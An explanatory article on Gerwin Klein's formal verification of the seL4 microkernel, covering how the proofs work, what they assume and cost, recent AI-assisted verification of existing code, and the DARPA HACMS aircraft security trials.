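# Gerwin Klein on formally verified software and high-assurance systems

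## Klein's career and what the seL4 proof established

Gerwin Klein is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. In 2009, a team he led completed the first such machine-checked proof for a general-purpose operating-system kernel, seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can defeat every protection the software above it relies on.

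For his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich, which he finished in 2003, Klein proved a safety property of the Java bytecode verifier, the component that inspects compiled Java programs before they run and rejects those that would misuse data. He wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of proofs written by people or AI systems. In the same year he joined NICTA, Australia's national research centre for information technology, where he led the project that produced the seL4 proof. NICTA and its seL4 work later became part of Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO. On 14 April 2021, according to Proofcraft (2026), Klein started the company with June Andronick and Rafal Kolanski, both co-authors of the 2009 proof. Proofcraft now does much of the work of extending the seL4 proofs. Klein is its chief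 scientist and chairs the technical steering committee of the seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel.

On 11 February 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, published an interview with Klein by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director. The interview was prompted by a forthcoming paper, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), which brings together almost a decade of work on seL4. Muehlhauser asked about code not designed for verification, proofs for much larger programs, the role of probability in verification, and autonomous systems.

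### Specifications, proofs and small kernels

Testing runs a program on some inputs and compares the results with what the tester expected. A kernel has far more possible states than anyone could try, so a clean test run leaves most of them unexamined. Formal verification gives every statement of the programming language an exact mathematical meaning, then uses logic alone to prove that all possible runs satisfy the specification. The specification states precisely, in logic, what the system must do or must never do. The seL4 proof ran to about 200,000 lines in 2009, too long for a human referee to check reliably, so it matters that a proof assistant checks it.

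seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few mechanisms that need privileged access to the hardware. Klein told MIRI that it had on the order of 10,000 lines of C, against a few million for Linux. It handles threads and their scheduling, virtual memory, interrupts, and messages between programs. Device drivers, file systems and network software all run outside it as ordinary programs. It also controls access, by means of capabilities: tokens, stored where programs cannot forge them, that each confer a specific right over a specific object. A program that holds no capability for a region of memory cannot ask the kernel for access to it.

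seL4's small size made a proof feasible, but the proof was still difficult. Nearly every function in a microkernel depends on the others, and the team could not at first divide the problem into parts to verify separately.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, connected three descriptions of the same kernel, each more detailed than the one above it.

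The abstract specification, at the top, defines what every system call does, including the exact format of its arguments, but not how the kernel does it. Where several results are acceptable, it allows all of them. For instance, its scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, with no rule for choosing.

The executable specification describes how the kernel works. For example, its scheduler searches a set of queues, highest priority first, and picks the first runnable thread it finds. To produce the specification, the team first wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a programming language whose programs resemble mathematical definitions, and connected it to a hardware simulator so that developers could try real programs on it early. A tool then translated the Haskell into Isabelle/HOL. A fault in the translator would not invalidate the final result, because the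 proof is about the translated definitions and the C code, not the Haskell prototype.

The C code comes last, and Klein's team wrote it by hand, partly for speed and partly because Haskell programs need a runtime bigger than the kernel itself, which would also have had to be verified. Before proving anything about the C, the team had to define in Isabelle/HOL what C programs mean, starting with a model of memory as a map from addresses to bytes. The programmers also gave up some C features, such as "goto" statements and calls through function pointers.

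The link between neighbouring levels is refinement. Write B(X) for the set of behaviours of a description X, where a behaviour is a sequence of states that user programs could observe. Then X refines Y when B(X) ⊆ B(Y): everything X can do, Y allows. The team proved two such theorems,

B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification)

and since inclusion is transitive, B(C code) ⊆ B(abstract specification). This is functional correctness.

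In a toy example of this inclusion, a table has four slots, numbered 0 to 3, and slots 1 and 3 are free. The specification represents the table as the set of free slots, {1, 3}, and describes an operation that returns any free slot and removes it from the set, or reports an error if there is none. The code represents the table as four bits, 0101, scans from the left and returns the first free slot. The specification allows either slot 1 or slot 3, and the code returns slot 1, so the code refines the specification. If a bug in the loop made the code return slot 2, the proof would fail because the specification doesn't allow that result.

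Nobody can list all the runs of a real kernel, so the proof uses forward simulation, a method that checks one step at a time. The method starts with a relation R between the two representations. In the toy case, R(s, σ) holds when bit i of s is 1 exactly for the slots i in the set σ. The next task is to show that whenever R(s, σ) holds and the code can move from s to s′, the specification can move from σ to some σ′ such that R(s′, σ′) holds. For example, when 0101 becomes 0001, {1, 3} becomes {3}, and the two still match. If the starting states match and every step preserves the match, entire runs match, however long.

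For seL4, the steps are system calls, faults and interrupts. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold in every state the kernel can reach. The step-by-step argument can assume an invariant only after someone has proved that no kernel operation breaks it. One invariant is that if a capability exists for replying to a thread, that thread must be waiting for a reply.

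### What the theorem rules out

Proving only that the code's behaviours are a subset of those the specification allows would be a weak guarantee, because a program with no behaviours would also satisfy it. Klein's team also proved that the code never fails and that every system call finishes and returns control to the calling program or another one. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel cannot crash, loop forever, follow a null pointer or overrun a buffer. The theorem covers buggy and malicious applications because the model lets user programs change any memory they can access in any way.

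Student projects and a port to another processor had turned up 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification then found another 144. Many were simple slips. For example, the interrupt controller on the team's Arm board returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code checked for null instead.

The proof does not rule out errors in the specification itself. Klein and colleagues conceded in 2009 that a cynic could describe their result as a proof that the code has exactly the bugs of its specification. They replied, fairly, that the specification is about a third as long as the code and uses simpler concepts, and that whole classes of error cannot occur in it. But part of this problem is still open. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody had proved that the abstract specification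 matches what a developer would expect from reading seL4's reference manual. The difficult cases are calls such as "receive", which may block until some other program acts, with any number of unrelated kernel operations in between. Sison's group at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) had nearly finished the proofs for a few such cases in mid-2026.

### Security, proved at the top and carried down

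The best way to reduce that risk is to prove that the specification has the properties people want from it. The first such property proved for seL4 was integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without authorisation. The proof starts from a policy, a graph that sorts threads and memory into labelled groups and records what each group may do to the others. If the kernel's state conforms to the policy, a kernel operation can make only the changes that the policy authorises outside the running program's own group. A second theorem, authority confinement, shows that no program can acquire more authority than the policy grants it, so the state still conforms after the operation and integrity holds for the next one too. The policy has to be sensible, so it cannot, for example, let an untrusted program grant rights across group boundaries.

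The team proved all this about the abstract specification, without reasoning about the C code. That was enough because B(C code) is a subset of B(abstract specification), so any property shared by every behaviour of the specification also holds for every behaviour of the C code. In the toy case, one can see from the set {1, 3} and the rule for choosing from it that the allocator never hands out an occupied slot, without examining the bits or the loop.

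Confidentiality, the guarantee that a program cannot learn data without authorisation, is harder to carry down from the specification to the code. Suppose the slot-picking code returned slot 1 when another program's secret bit was 0, and slot 3 when it was 1. The specification allows both results, so this code still refines it, but the code leaks the secret. To tell whether a program has learned a secret, one must compare two runs that differ only in the secret and check whether the program could see any difference, so confidentiality is not a property of single runs. If a specification leaves open a choice that programs can see, code can refine the specification and still make that choice depend on a secret.

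Klein and colleagues dealt with this by making a second version of the abstract specification, deterministic in everything that a program could observe across a boundary, and proving confidentiality for that version. They also had to change the kernel. Under the original scheduler, activity in one part of the system could influence when another part ran, so they introduced a fixed timetable for switching between isolated partitions. The theorem holds under rather restrictive conditions. All interrupts except the timer's must be off, so device drivers have to keep checking their devices, and no partition may have the right to destroy a resource it shares with another. In June 2026, Proofcraft delivered a verified change that allows a system to load different timetables for different phases of its operation.

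Another extension took the proof down to the compiled binary. In 2009 the team had trusted GCC to translate its C into machine code correctly. One way to avoid that assumption was to switch to CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, but when the team tried this, the verified kernel crashed. The scripts that assemble the compiled pieces into one file relied on features of GCC that the C standard does not guarantee. The fault was easy to fix, but it confirmed that trusting GCC had been a substantive assumption.

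The team settled on checking the compiler's output, regardless of how the compiler works. A tool reads the binary, uses a detailed model of the Arm instruction set to compute what each function does, and translates the result and the corresponding C function into a common form. Automatic solvers then try to prove that the binary function refines the C function. With GCC at a moderate optimisation setting, this succeeded for all the C functions in the original proof except the few that manipulate hardware directly. At the higher setting that developers normally use, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by the time of the 2014 paper. The checking tool must still be trusted, but that is much less to trust than a whole compiler and linker.

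### What the proof takes for granted

In the 2009 proof, the team assumed the correctness of the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the management of the processor's caches, the boot code, and the hardware. The boot code made up about 1,200 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, so the proof covered about 7,500.

The compiler is the only item on the list that users no longer have to trust, and only on some processors. Binary verification first succeeded on 32-bit Arm, and Heiser (2021) announced the same result for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design, in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. The May 2026 version of the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists binary correctness only under 32-bit Arm, so it is unclear whether the RISC-V result still applies to the current kernel. The Foundation is now paying for work to extend the tools, which Nick Spinale describes in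 *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). Users still have to trust the compiler on 64-bit Arm and Intel processors.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the other assumptions of 2009 still stand, along with some that need more explanation. Devices that write to memory directly, without going through the processor, could overwrite the kernel, so the proof assumes that they are absent or behave properly. In practice, that means verifying their drivers. In part of the argument about virtual memory, people rather than Isabelle had to check that the list of necessary conditions was complete. Earlier research has shown that most of these assumptions could be proved with enough work. The exception is the correctness of physical hardware, since no proof can exclude a faulty chip.

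The record since 2009 suggests that the proof's assumptions matter in practice. In *seL4 Proofs*, the seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code over more than 15 years of testing and use. In the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about compilers and hardware. The Foundation has an obvious interest in this record, but the pattern is what one would expect if the proof is sound and its boundaries are where the team placed them.

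The seL4 proof also relies on its proof checker, Isabelle/HOL. This is among the lesser worries, because only a small core of Isabelle/HOL's code could let a false theorem through, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. Such cores can still have bugs, however, and in July and August 2026 soundness bugs came to light in the core of Lean, another widely used proof assistant. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which included two new proof checkers with machine-checked proofs of their own.

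### Coverage in 2026

Each theorem holds for particular processors and settings. Combining the Foundation's list with later announcements gives this picture:

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (one board) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | since August 2026 | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | since 2021 | announced 2021, not on the current list |
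| 64-bit Intel | yes | no | no | no |

The newest proof, which covers confidentiality on 64-bit Arm, needed new techniques. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains in the summit abstracts that this version of the kernel supports virtual processors and floating-point arithmetic, whose data can stay in physical registers when the kernel switches programs.

In June 2026 Proofcraft also completed the functional-correctness proof, on RISC-V, for the kernel's mixed-criticality configuration, which is meant for machines such as cars, where vital and less vital tasks share a processor and the vital ones must get the processor time they need. The proof had been on the project's agenda for years because the configuration changes large parts of the kernel. A port of the proof to 64-bit Arm is to follow. A single kernel running across several processor cores remains unverified. Klein is working on a simpler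 arrangement, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4.

The largest gap in the security theorems is that they do not cover timing. Suppose one program holds a secret that a second program on the same processor must not learn. Both use the same caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data. By choosing which of its own data to access, the first program can push the second's data out of the cache. The second can detect this by measuring how long its next steps take, so information can pass between them even though they share no memory. The confidentiality theorem does not address such timing channels because the models behind it do not include time.

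Heiser's group at UNSW has been working on a defence called time protection. The kernel either divides shared hardware resources between programs or clears them at every switch, then waits until a fixed moment before running the next program so that the time spent clearing reveals nothing. In *Where are we with time protection?*, Sison (2026) reported that the effort to verify this for seL4 was still under way in September 2026, though a new approach had stopped the work from constantly breaking the existing correctness proofs. The hardware may be the harder obstacle. Qian Ge, then a doctoral student in the group, examined x86 and Arm processors and found that they offered no way to clear some of the state involved, and that certain channels were impossible to close. The group now has the missing features on Cheshire, an experimental RISC-V platform developed with ETH Zürich, but a finished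 proof would apply only to machines that have those features.

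## What verification costs and whether it scales

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, while many of the systems people depend on have millions. Klein's view is that verification can reach larger systems if engineers design code for it and use abstraction so that one proof serves the next. The rival view is that automation, which now means AI, can verify ordinary code much as it stands. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, made the economic case for AI. Language models can safely write proofs, he argued, because a proof checker rejects every invalid one and forces another attempt. If proofs became vastly cheaper as a result, people could afford to verify far more software.

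### What the seL4 proof cost

Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying the seL4 kernel took far more work than writing it. Writing it took 2.2 person-years, nearly all of it spent on the Haskell prototype and only about two person-months on the C code. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which roughly nine went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

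The table below gives these figures per line of code, assuming 220 working days in a year. It divides the effort spent on the kernel by all 8,700 lines of C, and the verification effort by the 7,500 lines the proof covered.

| Work | Person-years | Person-days per line of C |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 | 0.06 |
| Proof of seL4 itself | 11 | 0.32 |
| Proof including tools and libraries | 20 | 0.59 |
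| Estimated proof for a similar new kernel | 6 | 0.18 |

A line of C that took about half an hour to design and write took more than two and a half hours to verify, not counting time spent on the tools.

The common summary of the project, "20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof", is misleading, and Gernot Heiser, a co-author of the 2009 paper, has corrected it. The paper's breakdown shows that almost half of the 20 person-years went into things a second project would not have to build again. The 200,000 lines include libraries and tool-generated proofs. Without them, about 165,000 lines remain, which lowers the ratio from 27 lines of proof per line of C to 22. A better starting estimate for another kernel is therefore 11 person-years or fewer, although the estimate of six person-years assumed the same methods and came from the people who knew them best.

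Six person-years for the proof and two for the kernel would total eight, twice what a standard cost model predicted for building seL4 conventionally with no assurance. The team also compared the cost with that of certification under the Common Criteria, a scheme in which evaluators certify the security of products. The 2009 paper gives a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for the second-highest level, or $87 million for seL4. But *Proof Statistics*, a web page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts it at $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. Neither source explains the tenfold difference. Even at the lower price, seL4's 22 person-years would have cost less than certification if a person-year cost less than about $390,000. But a customer who needed the certificate would still have had to pay for it.

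### Why large statements need very large proofs

More than half of the 11 person-years went into invariants, since the team had to check each one against every part of the kernel.

This also made it hard to guess from a change's length how much work it would take. One new system call, which combined a short sequence of existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Reply capabilities, which let a program answer a call exactly once, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because they broke assumptions about capabilities throughout the kernel. In return, the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the code it had verified.

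Klein and his colleagues then looked for ways to predict the effort verification takes. For *Productivity for Proof Engineering* (2014), Staples, Jeffery, Klein and others collected data on nine projects connected with seL4. They found that effort rose roughly in proportion to the length of the proof, both for whole projects and for individual people. This alone is little help to a manager, since nobody knows how long a proof will be before writing it.

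Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), again including Klein, looked for something that a manager could measure earlier. Their *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* covers 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and the two largest software proofs in a public archive of Isabelle work. They measured the size of a lemma's statement by counting the distinct definitions needed to express it, including the definitions behind those definitions. They measured its proof by total length, including the proofs of the other lemmas it relied on. In each project, proof size P grew roughly with the square of statement size S:

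P ≈ c·S²

where c is a constant that differs between projects. If effort is proportional to P, doubling the size of the statement quadruples the effort.

Suppose c is 1 and a system's correctness statement has size 100. Proving it in one piece takes 100² = 10,000 units of proof. Ten independent modules with statements of size 10 take 10 × 10² = 1,000 units, and a theorem of size 30 that joins them takes another 900. The total is 1,900 units, less than a fifth of the 10,000. But if the modules share so much data that each needs a statement of size 40, they take 10 × 40² = 16,000 units, which is more than proving the whole system in one piece.

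A microkernel resembles the last case, since almost everything in it depends on everything else. Klein told MIRI that larger systems need less of this interdependence, partly because they can use a kernel to keep their modules separate. If he is right, verification could cost less per line for the software that runs on a kernel than for the kernel itself.

The quadratic relation gives this view some support, but it doesn't reliably predict how much effort a proof will take. All the data came from proofs that experts wrote in Isabelle, much of it from one kernel, and individual lemmas could lie far from the curve. The fit improved when the researchers ignored definitions that a statement mentioned but its proof did not need, and nobody can be sure in advance which those are. A pattern across thousands of lemmas also doesn't show that dividing a particular system would save as much effort as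 the formula predicts.

### Proofs that serve more than once

Klein's main evidence for the value of abstraction is the proof of integrity. It took a twentieth of the effort of verifying the code, because his team could work with the abstract specification alone. That is between half a person-year and one person-year, depending on whether the original effort includes work on the tools. But the team had already completed the refinement proof, and anyone starting with unverified code would have to do both proofs. The saving therefore matters most for systems about which people want to prove many properties.

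Proofs can also be reused when seL4 is ported to new hardware. Klein reported in 2025 that the share of seL4's Arm platforms with a verified configuration had risen from 13% to 90%. A proof that depends on one board's memory addresses and other settings has to change for the next board, but a platform-generic proof holds for any board whose settings meet certain conditions. Verifying another board can then require only checking those conditions, and one port needed no proof engineers. This is strong evidence that careful abstraction reduces the work needed for the next proof, although two boards with similar processors have far more in common than two programs usually do.

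By 2014 Klein's group had also had some initial success in generating code from specifications together with the corresponding proofs. He told MIRI that year that this could make high-assurance systems "dramatically cheaper" if it worked on a larger scale. Reusing proofs and generating them with the code both require engineers to plan for verification from the start, so neither helps with the enormous amount of existing software.

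### AI proofs of existing code

In 2014, Klein thought nobody was likely to attempt a proof like seL4's for code not designed for verification, though he said this could change in five to ten years as techniques improved. He considered verifying code after the fact undesirable anyway, because it starts too late. If it found serious problems, he asked, "what can you do about them if everything is set in stone already?" In his experience, engineers who planned for a proof also produced better and more elegant designs.

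Researchers have since used the seL4 proofs to test AI. *Stepwise*, a paper presented at the systems conference OSDI in 2026, describes a program in which a language model proposes proof steps and Isabelle checks them. It proved 77.6% of a benchmark of theorems from the seL4 project. People had already written seL4's trusted specification, stated every theorem, broken the larger arguments into lemmas and found the invariants. Finding and proving invariants had taken most of the original effort, so proving 77.6% of the theorems is much less than 77.6% of the work. The seL4 proofs have also been public since 2014, so the model may have been trained on some of them. Still, the result shows that AI can do much of the routine work in a project designed for verification.

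AI had a tougher test in October 2026, on code that nobody had designed for proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods firm, used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library therefore already had small test programs written by people, which supplied the specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem is that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks.

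The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs came to about 180 million lines in Rocq, another proof assistant. At the seL4 project's rate of 11 person-years for 165,000 lines, people would have needed about 12,000 person-years to write that much. The comparison is crude, since Claude's proofs may be much wordier than a person's, but it shows that the proportion between proof length and human effort does not hold when a machine writes the proof. Klein and his colleagues had hoped to base their cost estimates on that proportion.

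Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. This partly answers Klein's objection, because the maintainers of open-source libraries can apply a fix at any time. A fault in the basic design of a system would be much harder to fix so late.

The theorem is far weaker than functional correctness. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it, unless one of the tests checked the output. The theorem also applies only to the tested entry points of single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Claude found no proof for some targets.

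Few people run these libraries in that form. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most users have x86 or Arm processors and a different standard C library, glibc. On the x86 processor that Leip's team studied, glibc's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions, while the simpler library's RISC-V version has 14. The team began work in mid-September and by the end of October had a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program linked with glibc. The proof covers every run from start to exit, but it assumes one processor model and does not rule out a crash before the program's main function begins.

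Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a data compression method, conforms to the published standard. This is much closer to what Klein's team proved, and the code was written without verification in mind. But a compression routine is much simpler than a kernel, whose operations all act on the same data.

In November, Google DeepMind announced a proof of stronger properties for a single library. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to verify parts of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They proved, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. The proofs concern the unmodified library, compiled to Arm machine code. Earlier proofs about Signal's protocol had not been connected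 to the code in this way.

People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed that it established the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. Users still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of the processor's instructions. By comparison, seL4's abstract specification had 4,900 lines, though its users must also trust the team's definition of C.

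EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the agents worked on a small test program built around the library for one-to-one messaging. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the proofs don't cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or leaks through side channels such as timing. Within those limits, the theorems establish more of what users care about than a proof that the code doesn't crash would. They don't establish functional correctness, because they restrict what an attacker can learn or forge without describing everything the library should do.

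Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". These cases support his complaint, since the phrase covers a library that does not crash, a messaging protocol that does not leak secrets and a kernel that does exactly what its specification allows.

### Who writes the specification

Klein was right that retrospective verification would become practical, although it took about 12 years and came through language models, which he did not mention. But the 2026 results count against his view that it is undesirable. The libraries Claude repaired were already in wide use, and waiting for someone to redesign them would have left the bugs in place.

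His case for designing software with verification in mind has held up better, and AI has strengthened it in one respect by making proofs less work for software designed this way too. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company verifies new algorithms for the cryptographic library used in Windows. Developers write the algorithms in the safe part of Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors, and verification proceeds as they write. AI agents help produce the proofs, which establish that the code computes the results required by specifications derived from published standards.

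Even when proofs are cheaper, engineers still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of abstractions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the cases above support their argument. Each project began with a usable account of what the code should do. Anthropic and Theorem had existing tests for the 123 libraries and a published standard for zlib, while Google DeepMind had the security guarantees that cryptographers had defined for Signal's protocol. Much ordinary software has no comparable account, and its users may disagree about whether a behaviour is a bug. To verify more than the absence of crashes, engineers have to work out what such code is meant to do after it is written, which is much of the work Klein wanted them to do at the start.

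## Whether a small verified kernel can secure a large system

Klein argues that if a verified kernel enforces the boundaries between a large system's parts, engineers can concentrate on the few parts that a critical property depends on. They can leave most of the system unverified and don't even need to write a specification for all of it. He gave MIRI two reasons. First, if two components have no connection and the kernel keeps them separate, neither can influence the other, so engineers can verify each one separately. Second, engineers can arrange the components so that the arrangement itself provides most of the property they want. Critics reply that large systems often fail in ways that such boundaries don't prevent.

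### How capabilities separate components

seL4 separates components by means of its capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that grant rights over threads, memory and other kernel objects. Suppose an aircraft has a camera program and a navigation program. The designer creates an endpoint, which is a kernel object that carries messages, and gives the camera program a capability to send to it and the navigation program a capability to receive from it. Neither gets a capability for the other's memory or threads.

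An attacker who takes over the camera program can send any message to the navigation program, but can't overwrite its code or stop it. The integrity theorem guarantees that the camera program can change nothing outside itself except the navigation program's message buffer and its state as a thread waiting for a message. Authority confinement prevents the camera program from ever acquiring further rights. The kernel doesn't check whether the messages are true, so the navigation program still has to handle false ones.

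A component can also be a virtual machine running all of Linux, so designers can put millions of lines of unverified code behind a boundary that the small verified kernel enforces.

### The protected log file

Klein illustrated the value of a good arrangement with a critical device that keeps a log. The logging component should access only its own log files, and only to write to them. No other component should be able to write to them.

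The last requirement takes a lot of work to prove in a monolithic system. Engineers must prove either that every program with permission to write files does not change the log, or that the access control of a complex file system is correct. Klein's alternative is to place a small filter between the file system and the other programs that write to it. The filter rejects any request to write to the log and passes on the rest. The other programs have no capability for the file system, so they cannot bypass the filter.

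The engineers then have to prove that the filter makes the right decision, which is easy for such a small program. They can see from the design that every route from the other programs to the file system passes through the filter. They also need to know that the running system follows the design, which depends on the kernel and on which capabilities each program received at startup. Each request takes slightly longer as a result.

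In a real device, the filter must also recognise the log under every name the file system accepts. A faulty file system could still damage the log by putting a permitted write in the wrong place. Unless the log has its own storage, the file system therefore stays in the trusted computing base (the hardware, software and assumptions that must be right for the guarantee to hold). But the engineers no longer have to examine every program that writes files.

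### The HACMS trials

The main test of this approach was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Klein and his colleagues described it in 2018 in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Their part of the programme used two aircraft: a hobbyist's quadcopter, which all the researchers could work on, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Other teams worked on land vehicles.

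DARPA hired professional security testers to attack the original aircraft first. They broke in in less than an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), which Klein co-wrote. By 2013 they had gained enough control of the helicopter to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

The helicopter had a flight computer, which flew it, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. The mission computer's software was a single application of 87,000 lines running on Linux. The team moved it onto seL4 in four steps:

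1. They put the existing software, with its copy of Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself, but it made the next step possible.
2. They split the software between several virtual machines and allowed only the communication that each one needed.
3. They rewrote the critical parts to run directly on seL4, without Linux. They wrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management code in Ivory, a language that rules out many memory errors, and left the camera software in a Linux virtual machine.
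4. They worked out what an attacker could do from inside each component. From the network component, an attacker could alter or inject only encrypted messages, and the cryptography component would reject those. From the camera's virtual machine, an attacker could send false data to the mission manager, which checked what it received.

Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of this work.

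Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, recalls in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the testers had the source code and documentation and attended design meetings. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that they spent six weeks attacking the modified helicopter without success. They then received full administrative control of the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it, but could not break out of it. In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight with people on board and added an attack through an infected USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight. In their final report, the testers reported finding no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in the formally verified components.

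The camera test is the best evidence for Klein's argument. The testers controlled a complete Linux system, but the kernel isolated it from the rest of the aircraft except for a narrow channel to a component that checked its input.

The comparison between the original and modified aircraft is weaker evidence about the kernel, because the team changed so much else. The original quadcopter's communications were unencrypted, for instance, which can be fixed without a verified kernel. Researchers also rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, by DARPA's count, so little old software remained for the kernel to protect. The helicopter kept more of its original code, but by the end the new technology made up most of its software too.

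Klein and his co-authors acknowledged in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that an informal argument still connected their theorems to the security of the whole system. DARPA's statement that the testers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay inside the camera's partition is therefore too strong. The tool that built the final software was mostly unverified, and the helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system with no proof. The team accepted that operating system because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The security requirements also excluded radio jamming and treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate.

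The rest of the case for the aircraft's security comes from testing, which can miss flaws. A few skilled people attacked a few vehicles for a limited time, and most of the published accounts come from people who ran the programme or worked on it. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacking conference DEF CON and invited anyone to attack it. Those who tried also failed, according to Gernot Heiser, whose group had helped build it, but the event was short.

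### Why correct parts can make an unreliable system

The main objection is that a system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved. Anjana Rajan, a former White House official responsible for technology security, raised it in a keynote to seL4's developers and users on 1 September 2026. "Local correctness does not translate to system reliability," she wrote in her abstract, which the seL4 Foundation published. Rajan supports verification and regards kernels like seL4 as a beginning.

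A system can still fail when the kernel enforces every boundary between components. Drivers run outside the kernel, and a bad network driver can cut an aircraft off from its operator without touching any other component's memory. The configuration can also be wrong. A system like the helicopter's has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and if one capability goes to the wrong component, the kernel will enforce the wrong policy. Application logic can fail even when every component meets its own specification. For example, an aircraft could crash because one component sends altitudes in feet and another reads them as metres.

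Isolating a fault also doesn't restore the service that failed. Yanyan Shen and Dhammika Elkaduwe, who work on an seL4-based operating system at the carmaker NIO, explain in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) that restarting a driver is fairly simple, but restarting a file server is harder because it keeps information about every program that uses it. That information has to be recovered, and all those programs have to reconnect and repeat their interrupted requests.

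Klein's team had conceded part of this in 2018, when they said that their method could express only properties that a system's architecture enforces, and that it would bring diminishing returns where a property depended on too many trusted components or on very large ones. The dispute is therefore largely about how many important properties an architecture can enforce. An architecture can largely ensure that only an authorised operator commands a helicopter, but it can do much less to ensure that the helicopter avoids a power line, because that depends on what the sensors detect and how the flight software responds.

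### Extending proof beyond the kernel

The most complete reply concerns configuration. In HACMS, designers described their components and connections in a framework called CAmkES. CAmkES generated the detailed list of kernel objects and capabilities, and an Isabelle proof that the list gave components the same authority over one another as the description did. At startup, a program called the initialiser creates everything on the list. Klein's colleagues had proved a precise model of the initialiser correct, but not its code. Proofcraft has now started on the initialisation proof for 64-bit Arm.

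Drivers are harder to verify because the proof needs an accurate model of the device. Junming Zhao of UNSW reported in 2025 that her group had verified a fast, realistic Ethernet driver written in Pancake, a language they had designed for verification. They believed it was the first such proof for a non-trivial device. At the 2026 summit, Michal Podhradsky of the research company Galois said his team had verified an existing Ethernet driver, written in C for a deployed system, using a model of the device based on its datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW pointed out at the same meeting that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. His group uses an open-source chip, so it can derive its specifications from the hardware design instead.

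Engineers can also reason about components together. For HACMS, Cofer and colleagues gave each component a contract stating its assumptions about its inputs and what it guaranteed in return. A tool then tried to prove that the whole system would meet its own contract if every component met its contract, and produced a counterexample when it found that this did not follow. Such a tool would catch the mismatch between feet and metres if the contracts specified units. The team used it to check that the helicopter would accept commands only from ground stations with the right level of authority. The proof was about a model of the system, so engineers still had to show by other means that each component's code met its contract.

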